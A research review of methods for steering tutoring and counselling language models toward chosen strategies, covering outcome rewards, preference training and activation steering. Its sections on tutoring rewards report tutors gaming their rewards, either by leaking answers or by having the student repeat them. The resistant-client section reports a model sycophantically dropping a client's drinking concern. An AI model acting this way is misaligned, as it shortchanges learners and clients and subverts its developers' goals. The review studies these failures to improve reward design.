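The client's state may also influence which strategies the counsellor uses. A counsellor has more to praise when a client is already recovering, and more pain to reflect when the client is still struggling. The link with affirmation held when Inaba checked the timing within sessions and differences between counsellors, but it is still a correlation. It is also modest, at −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. When a model trained on the Japanese sessions predicted counselling quality from the mix of strategies in ESConv, its predictions had a correlation of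 only −0.07 with emotional change. The Japanese clients were counsellors playing a part, so they may have responded to good technique as much as to relief.

Even if affirmation helps, rewarding it could easily produce flattery. Inaba warns that indiscriminate praise from a language model may turn into sycophancy. Zhu and colleagues try to exclude such praise from their definition of affirmation in motivational interviewing. The counsellor must sound genuine and refer to something specific about the client, such as having avoided sweets throughout the holidays, so general cheerleading doesn't count. A classifier used as a reward would have to make the same distinction reliably.

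### Rewarding a student's later success

Tutoring in mathematics has an outcome that a program can check. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used GRPO to train a tutor with 7 billion parameters on conversations with a Llama model that plays the student. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times, and LLM judges check whether the tutor leaked the answer or taught unhelpfully. The reward is

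$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}}),$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the student's attempts that are correct, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise.

Giving the answer away therefore earns more reward than hinting whenever it raises the student's success rate by more than $\lambda$. Suppose the student succeeds 50% of the time with hints and 95% with the answer. With $\lambda = 0.25$, giving the answer earns 0.70 and hinting earns 0.50. With $\lambda = 0.5$, giving the answer earns 0.45, which is less than hinting.

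The table shows the results on 500 new problems. A different model from the training judge checked for leaks.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Gain in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

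A larger penalty generally reduces both leaks and success, but the middle rows don't follow the pattern. The success rate can't exceed 1, so under the formula a leak should never raise the reward when $\lambda$ is 1 or more, yet the tutors trained with those penalties still leaked. The training judge may have missed some leaks, or training may have stopped too early. The formula also has a loophole. A single rejection triggers the full penalty, so once a conversation is bound to fail, further help doesn't lower the reward.

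Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained a tutor on the judges' verdicts alone, which allows a rough comparison between rewarding judged teaching and rewarding outcomes. This tutor leaked in 3.4% of conversations and raised the student's success by only 7.6 points. Two similar tutors whose reward included the student's success leaked in 5.3% and 6.9% of conversations and raised success by 12.6 and 20.5 points. Including the student's success in the reward seems to have made the tutor more useful but also led to a few more leaks.

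However, the student retook the problem it had just discussed, with the whole conversation still available, so a student that copied the answer would score as well as one that understood the method.

### Testing the student on a new problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, set three conditions under which a reward for learning should favour teaching over telling:

1. The test is a new problem that needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story.
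2. During the test, the student can see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's.
3. Telling has a cost. If a judge finds that the tutor handed over the solution or said something false, the conversation earns −0.2 whatever the student learned.

Conversations that pass the judge earn a reward based on the student's success rate on the new problem before and after the lesson:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}.$$

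If the student solves the problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the teaching and 10 of 16 afterwards, the success rate rises by 0.375 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. Dividing by the room for improvement makes progress on hard problems count as much as progress on easy ones. If the student gets worse, the reward is the change in success rate, without the division. Long-winded teaching reduces any positive reward.

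The researchers trained tutors of several sizes this way. For the smallest, they also removed one condition at a time. The last column shows how often a separate scorer preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded lesson.

| Tutor with 4 billion parameters | Simulated learning gain | Gave away the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
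| No cost for telling or for errors | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Student keeps the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test repeats the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% in the third row is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's turns reached the student empty, and an empty turn can't reveal anything.

The student model's learning gain is almost the same in every row, whether the tutor told it the solution or it had to work more out for itself. If telling and teaching earn the same reward, training does not discourage telling. Hiding the tutor's words doesn't fully solve this, because the tutor can state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which puts the answer in the student's own notes. The researchers saw tutors do this during development.

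The third condition reduced telling the most, and it is close to a label reward because a judge reads the conversation and checks for one kind of move, supplying the solution. So an outcome reward that works fairly well already depends on judging what the tutor did. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

After training, the largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, beat the human teacher's reply 89% of the time on one set of lessons, up from 82%, but on another set its win rate fell from 84% to 82%. In simulated lessons with a student model not used in training, a judge scored the tutor's support for the student's own work at 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.60 before training.

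#### Which moves the reward found

No teaching move appears by name in the reward, so researchers can use labels afterwards to see what the tutor learned. The table lists some of the moves made by the largest tutor, each as a share of the total.

| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
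| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying the answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Macina and colleagues regard the rise in requests for justification as a behaviour that emerged from training, but it wasn't entirely unprompted. The tutor's instructions during training included the advice that students remember best what they put into their own words, and the judge rejected conversations in which the tutor named the key method before the student had tried anything.

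Still, this is an advantage over gold labels. The human tutors in the comparison lessons used about 29% of their moves to give answers or solve the problem with the student. A reward for matching those tutors' labels would have taught the model to do the same.

Under the outcome reward, affirmation also stayed rare, and the tutor stopped assigning independent work altogether. Neither could raise the reward much, because the student was played by a language model, which doesn't get discouraged, and each lesson ended after one problem, too early for independent practice to show a benefit. Real learners may need both, and TACT's learners noticed the biggest improvement in encouragement.

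Researchers can add a missing quality to the reward by having a judge score it. *PEARL* includes emotional support among eight scored qualities. Training raised an outside judge's score for emotional support only from 90.7 to 93.3 out of 100, but the untrained model had little room to improve.

### Choosing a label for its effect

A model can also choose a label from a list and be rewarded for what happens next. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a two-part counsellor. A small model, the Thinker, picks one of 15 strategies, such as encouragement, redirection or confrontation, and a larger model writes the reply. The Thinker is first trained with SFT on labelled synthetic dialogues, but its reinforcement-learning reward doesn't use gold labels.

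| What happens in the session | Reward |
|---|---|
| The simulated client's emotional state improves | Up to +1 |
| It worsens | Down to −1 |
| The session advances to a later stage | +0.5 |
| The session advances while the client's emotional state is above 70 out of 100 | +2.5 |
| Each step of deviation from the current stage | −0.1 |

Choosing among 15 strategies is a far smaller problem than choosing among all possible sentences, and an expert can read the sequence of choices. However, the reward for moving to the next stage of the session with a contented client is two and a half times the maximum reward for improving the client's mood. The stages are those of a CBT session, such as setting an agenda and assigning homework, so much of this reward is for following a procedure rather than for affecting the client.

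Qin and colleagues found that the usual simulated clients drop their resistance after a few turns and follow the counsellor's lead, which makes weak counselling look successful. They therefore built clients that resist when the counsellor's approach confirms their fears, such as the fear that trying anything difficult will end in failure.

With these clients, the counsellor trained with reinforcement learning beat the SFT version on all five of an LLM judge's scores. The clients also rated its sessions a little higher, but their mood score fell from 3.29 to 3.25 and two symptom scores got slightly worse, even though the reward included their emotional state. The differences may mean little, because they are small and the same model played the clients and judged the sessions.

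Four CBT practitioners also rated 30 conversations from each of six systems. The trained Thinker did best when GPT-5.4 wrote its replies, averaging between 4.05 and 4.31 out of 5 for strategy, focus and progress. With the smaller writer, it scored 3.51 for progress, perhaps because it applied its strategies rigidly. Qin and colleagues argue that LLM judges overrate general-purpose chatbots, which often avoid a client's resistance by explaining psychology or asking for more information. The practitioners didn't rate those chatbots on their own, so their scores can't confirm this.

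### Gaining rapport and losing the goal

In motivational interviewing, clients often argue against the change they came to discuss. The counsellor should accept that they feel this way but keep the change under discussion, because keeping a client comfortable can still fail them. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) calls these aims relational attunement and goal persistence, and tests whether training against failures in one harms the other.

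They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In the main version, all the rejected replies were confrontational (they argued, warned or gave advice without permission). An LLM judge then compared each trained model's replies with its original replies in 142 new contexts. A figure of 50% means no change.

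| | Confrontational replies before training | Trained reply more persistent | Trained reply more attuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 38% | 55% |

All three models became less persistent, and only two became more attuned. In one example, a client said they drink five or six beers, but spread over a whole evening. The original model pointed out that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it. The trained model called the client's remark "a good point" and dropped the concern.

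Pushing a client and persisting with a goal often involve the same phrases, such as "have you considered", so training a model not to push can also remove its persistence. Training against the opposite failure, giving in to the client, had no clear effect because the models seldom gave in. Attunement and persistence don't have to conflict, though. When the researchers simply added an instruction to Qwen3's prompt, the judge found its replies more attuned 81% of the time, with no significant loss of persistence.

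Persistence is hard to judge. Three coders with counselling training barely agreed on it (a weighted kappa of 0.13), partly because one of them gave high marks for pushiness. Their majority view matched the judge's in 76% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. This gives some support to the direction of the result but less to its size.

Chen and colleagues trained against a labelled failure, but a reward for the client's mood could do similar damage. A model could easily keep a drinker content by agreeing that six beers are fine. How much the client drinks over the following months would expose the mistake, but no simulated conversation includes that.

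### Why training relies on simulated people

When a language model plays the student, it can take the same first lesson 16 times and forget each one, which lets GRPO compare the results. A real student can't start afresh each time. A typical training run in *The Assistance Dilemma* also used 256 conversations at each of 100 steps, or 25,600 in total, while the counselling-centre study had 610 clients from sessions recorded between 2017 and 2020. At that rate, real outcomes arrive far too slowly to train on directly.

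Simulating the student makes the training possible, but the outcome doesn't mean the same thing as it would for a real student. The student in *The Assistance Dilemma* takes its test straight after the lesson, with a perfect record of everything it wrote, so a tutor gets no credit for helping it remember. The student is also a single fixed model, so a tutor may learn to correct that model's particular mistakes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to test students later and on new problems, and that they haven't tried their tutors with real students.

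Simulated clients are also a problem because nobody can check their feelings the way a program checks an answer. CBT experts who reviewed the resistant clients agreed with the simulator in 74% to 81% of cases about how the client's emotion should change, depending on the underlying model. A counsellor trained on the simulator's judgements would sometimes earn reward for replies that the experts thought would upset the client.

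Human outcomes are more practical as a test than as a reward. Researchers could randomly assign a few hundred learners to either a tutor trained on labels or one trained on outcomes, then test the learners a week later without help.

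## Can the same control be had without reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning isn't needed if control means getting a model to carry out a strategy on request. A user can ask for a hint in the prompt, and activation steering, a newer technique, can push a model towards hinting without changing its parameters. Teaching a model to choose strategies well by default usually takes some training, but not necessarily reinforcement learning. We mostly don't know whether these methods match a label reward, because few studies have tried both on the same data.

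### Asking for a strategy in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model which strategy to use. In their study with simulated smokers, Zhu and colleagues give the model the selected motivational-interviewing strategies, instructions for each, and a description of the stage of the session, then ask it for the counsellor's next turn. This needs no training, but something still has to select the strategy.

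The model can choose the strategy itself. Sun and colleagues prompted language models to predict the counsellor's next strategy and then write a reply that follows it. GPT-4's predictions matched the human counsellor's strategy 50.0% of the time on the AnnoMI dataset and 33.6% on BiMISC, which has finer labels and often several per turn. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the two datasets, reached 63.6% and 47.2%.

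Six experts thought the replies written this way fitted the conversation and the principles of the method better than replies from an ordinary prompt. They also rated GPT-4's predicted strategies as more suitable than the gold labels. A reward for matching those labels would therefore have penalised some choices that the experts preferred.

The 55 lay raters disagreed about the replies. On AnnoMI, they gave GPT-4 an average of 3.68 for empathy when it followed a strategy and 3.94 when it didn't. This may be partly because following a strategy more than halved the length of GPT-4's replies. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, seemed slightly more empathetic with a strategy than without one.

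A model can also follow its own strategy loosely. In one example, GPT-4 chose to affirm a smoker who had cut down and then ask a closed question. It praised the smoker, but its first question, "How do you feel about your current smoking pattern", was open.

An advantage of prompting is that ordinary code can enforce rules about which strategy the model picks. *PsyProbe* (2026) describes a Korean counselling system that predicts two codes for each turn. The system deletes the first code from the list before predicting the second. If the first was a question or a reflection, it also deletes the other type of question or reflection, so the model can't pick two kinds of question, for example. A similar rule could stop a tutor from hinting three times in a row without a novelty reward.

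Predicting a strategy before replying seems to help less once a model has been fine-tuned on similar conversations. *Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic CBT sessions with eight strategies. Predicting the strategy raised overlap with the reference replies (ROUGE-L) by 1.3 to 3.2 points for six models without fine-tuning, but by only 0.5 to 0.9 points for five fine-tuned ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, but it had also generated the reference sessions.

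### Learning from better and worse replies

Preference training learns from pairs of better and worse replies to the same context, as in the DPO experiment on resistant clients. The DPO loss for a better reply $y_w$ and a worse reply $y_l$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $g(y)$ is the logarithm of the policy's probability for reply $y$ divided by the reference model's. Suppose "Look at your verb: when did this happen?" is the better reply and "Yesterday I went to the cinema" the worse one. Before training, the policy and the reference are the same, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the hint becomes twice as likely and the correction half as likely, the bracket equals $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the loss falls to 0.41.

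Like GRPO, DPO can teach a model that a reply is bad. But with DPO, researchers can collect and judge all the replies beforehand, so the model doesn't have to write new ones during training.

#### Searching for good strategies

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, create such pairs by exploring how a conversation might have gone. They start with 100 emotional-support dialogues and use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out different branches and returns more often to those that go well. Each branch is one of eight strategies, with a reply that uses it. The search repeats four steps:

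1. **Select.** Starting from the first message, it follows the branches with the highest value of
$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N+1},$$
where $Q$ is a branch's average score so far, $N$ is its number of visits, $P$ is a prior weight, and $c$ controls how much the search explores.
2. **Expand.** A language model rates the possible strategies at the new point. GPT-4o-mini writes the supporter's reply and the distressed person's answer.
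3. **Simulate.** The conversation continues for a few turns, always with the top-rated strategy. Another model scores the supporter's turns for empathy, information, human-likeness and choice of strategy.
4. **Update.** The average of these scores goes into $Q$ for every branch on the path.

Suppose the search has tried reassurance nine times, with an average score of 0.5, and has never tried a question, whose score starts at 0. With $c = 1$ and $P = 0.3$ for both, reassurance has a value of 0.59 and the question has a value of 0.90, so the search tries the question next.

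Zhao and colleagues then keep the finished conversations in which every supporter turn scored above a threshold, and pair those turns with low-scoring alternatives from the same point. This expanded the 100 dialogues to 423. The table compares DPO on these pairs with SFT on good replies from the same search. The strategy score is F1 averaged over strategies, so rare strategies count as much as common ones. A lower bias score is better.

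| | Strategy score: before, SFT, DPO | Bias: before, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8, 31.3, 34.5 | 1.18, 2.65, 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8, 21.5, 23.2 | 2.47, 2.45, 2.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.3, 31.4, 35.8 | 1.33, 1.55, 1.23 |

DPO improved both measures for all three models, although the strategy scores were still low. These runs used a light form of fine-tuning. When the researchers updated all of Gemma's parameters instead, the model was more biased after DPO (1.54) than after SFT (1.29).

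The jump in Llama's bias after SFT probably looks worse than it was. Wang and colleagues define bias as the standard deviation of the model's preferences for the eight strategies, with the preferences scaled to average 1. Its highest possible value is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, when one strategy has a preference of 8 and the rest have 0. A model can reach this limit while still using other strategies, if it overuses one and never misses a turn that calls for it. Llama must have used several, because a model that used only one couldn't score above 12.5 on the F1 measure.

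Human evaluators also preferred DPO's replies on four qualities, including sensitivity and effectiveness, choosing them 58% to 68% of the time and SFT's replies 16% to 22% of the time.

The search itself helped two of the three models. When the rejected replies used randomly chosen strategies instead of low-scoring ones, the strategy score dropped to 31.8 for Llama and 29.9 for Gemma, but Qwen's barely changed.

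#### When a plain instruction works better

Chen and colleagues also tested SFT in their experiment on resistant clients. In the table, 50% again means no change from the original Qwen3-8B.

| | More persistent | More attuned |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 45% | 81% |
| SFT on good replies | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |

The instruction did best of the three on both measures. DPO changed the model's writing only when the rejected replies were the model's own. Using scripted examples of bad counselling as rejected replies had little effect, because the model already avoided such replies. This isn't a general rule, since Zhao and colleagues' method worked with replies from GPT-4o-mini.

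#### A therapist model that dropped GRPO

Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, trained Llama-3.2-3B to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people change how they relate to difficult thoughts instead of trying to remove them. Mistral-Large wrote 100 sessions, and Tahir kept the best 50. He trained some models on these with SFT and others with ORPO, a preference method that combines the SFT loss with a penalty on rejected replies. Each model held 150 sessions with simulated patients, and a fine-tuned version of Mistral-Large scored the sessions.

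| | Fidelity to the therapy | Fidelity, with written reasoning | Empathy | Empathy, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3 | 26.9 | 5.45 | 5.29 |
| SFT | 22.1 | 24.8 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.5 | 29.6 | 5.76 | 5.68 |

SFT made the model worse than it was before training, and writing out its reasoning recovered only part of the loss. Tahir suggests that ORPO learned the process of therapy while SFT imitated its content. That would fit the worry about mechanical imitation, but 50 sessions is very little data, and SFT may have overfitted to them. The judge was a version of the model that wrote the sessions, but this doesn't obviously explain why ORPO beat SFT, since both learned from that model's output.

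Tahir also considered GRPO with LLM judges as the reward, but abandoned it because it required too much compute and because of repeated training failures, which he attributes to the model's small size and the difficulty of designing a smooth reward. His experience is useful, but it isn't a measured comparison. Size alone can't be the obstacle, since *MIThinker* used GRPO to train a separate planner of about the same size.

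### Training on the strategy that worked best

A model can also learn from the effects of strategies through ordinary SFT. In *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026), an untrained tutor wrote one reply for each of six strategies at the same point in a lesson. A simulated student attempted the problem ten times after each reply. If one strategy led to more correct answers than any other, its name and reply became a training example.

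The table shows the share of problems the simulated student had solved after at most five tutoring turns.

| | GSM8K (mathematics) | SVAMP (mathematics) | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTutor | 72.7% | 82.5% | 64.1% |
| Best single strategy, used every time | 66.4% | 79.9% | 54.0% |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor | 62.3% | 74.3% | 60.6% |
| Same base model, prompted to choose a strategy | 18.1% | 34.8% | 50.7% |

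AdaTutor beat a tutor trained by reinforcement learning on an outcome reward, but it had the advantage of learning from the same kind of simulated student used to test it. The test also repeats the problem from the lesson, which favours tutors that show the method, and 80.5% of AdaTutor's first moves on GSM8K were worked examples.

Prompting does poorly mostly because the model chooses strategies badly, rather than because it words its replies badly. When both systems used the same prewritten reply for each strategy, AdaTutor corrected 37.0% of initially wrong GSM8K answers after one turn, compared with 2.9% for the prompted tutor. When each system wrote its own replies, the figures were 39.1% and 4.7%.

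A stronger model needs less help choosing a strategy. In an earlier GSM8K test where GPT-4.1-mini wrote the replies, the student finished with 89.9% of problems solved when AdaTutor chose the strategy and 87.9% when GPT-4.1-mini chose it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Steering the model's activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to the activations as the model writes. Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, learned vectors for seven tutoring moves, including hint, feedback, assertion (giving the answer or an explanation) and metacognition (asking how the student feels about their understanding). For move $m$, the activations $h$ at layer $\ell$ become

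$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell^{(m)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With similar vectors for English lessons, a teacher could switch on "hint" and get "Look at your verb", or switch on "assertion" and get "Yesterday I went to the cinema", from the same prompt.

During training, Qwen3.5-9B writes replies with the current vectors applied, and a larger Qwen model, the judge, labels the move in each reply. Relevant and fluent replies that make the target move are preferred, and replies that make other moves are rejected. A loss similar to DPO's then adjusts the vectors, with extra weight on moves that the model often confuses with the target. Learning all seven moves took about five hours on four processors, with four more processors running the judge.

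This method is quite close to reinforcement learning with a label reward, since the model writes new replies and a judge labels them. But it leaves the model unchanged and produces a set of vectors that a user can switch on, strengthen or remove. Learning from new replies seems to improve control, because vectors learned from a fixed set of pairs gave less control over every move.

#### Offline results

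The table shows results at a strength of 1.5. The researchers kept all of StudyChat out of training.

| | Made the requested move | Relevant | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial (mathematics) | 88.9% | 75.0% | 87.9% |
| ConvoLearn (earth science) | 88.2% | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| StudyChat (undergraduate AI course) | 80.6% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

The control is strong, but a quarter of the replies on two datasets failed the relevance check, so between 64% and 75% of replies on MathDial were both relevant and made the requested move. The same model labelled moves in training and in the test, although its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels on 160 replies (kappa above 0.89).

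Steering strength has to be set carefully, because relevance and fluency fell sharply at strengths above 2. At a strength of 1, the feedback vector produced feedback only 48% of the time. Subtracting a little of the vectors for the four moves that the model most often confused with feedback raised this to 73%. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that many studies have found steering fragile, and that one fixed strength often works poorly across different inputs.

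Steering also isn't always better than prompting. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but only 51.4 for imitating public figures, compared with 89.1. A tutoring hint may resemble both tasks, because it has a recognisable style but also requires knowledge of the particular mistake. PIVOT's main comparison doesn't show whether steering beats prompting for hints, because its unsteered model had a general prompt that let it choose any move. A fairer test would prompt that model to give a hint.

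#### What teachers thought

Thirty teachers used sliders to control a tutor's moves in conversations with a simulated mathematics student. Afterwards, 22 preferred their steered conversation to one without steering, 3 preferred the unsteered one and 5 had no preference. They rated the tutor 4.23 out of 5 for being supportive without revealing too much, and 3.77 for how clearly the controls affected it.

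However, the teachers could adjust the sliders and regenerate the steered conversation until they were satisfied. They would probably have preferred the result to a single unsteered attempt even if the sliders did little. The settings also apply to the whole conversation, so a teacher has to step in whenever a student needs a different kind of help.

### Comparisons with a label reward

The table separates carrying out a requested strategy from choosing a good one and shows which methods researchers have compared with a label reward on the same data.

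| Method | Control on request | Better default choice | Compared with a label reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | Sometimes | Only with larger models |
| SFT | If the strategy is an input | Sometimes | Yes |
| Preference training | If the strategy is an input | Yes | No |
| SFT on the best strategy | Its choice can direct another model | Yes | No, only with an outcome reward |
| Steering | Yes | No | No |

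Preference training can offer both kinds of control if one model chooses the strategy and another writes the reply. *DecoupledESC* trains two such models for emotional support, so a person could replace the first model's choice before the second writes the reply.

The clearest comparison is with supervised fine-tuning. In the ESConv experiments by Zhu and colleagues, adding a label-match reward improved strategy accuracy only modestly. Nobody seems to have used the same labels to make preference pairs or steering vectors and compared the results.

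The nearest comparison with prompting is in Yang and colleagues' English-tutoring benchmark, where TACTutor roughly tied with the best of the larger prompted models. None of the models received a strategy to follow, so this compares their default choices. Kimi-k3, though larger, scored 0.618 overall, slightly below the untrained 4-billion-parameter model.

Yang and colleagues also prepared a version of SFT in which a judge picks the best of several replies that fit the intended strategy, and the model is trained on the chosen replies. Their main results don't include this version, although it would help show how much of TACTutor's improvement required GRPO.
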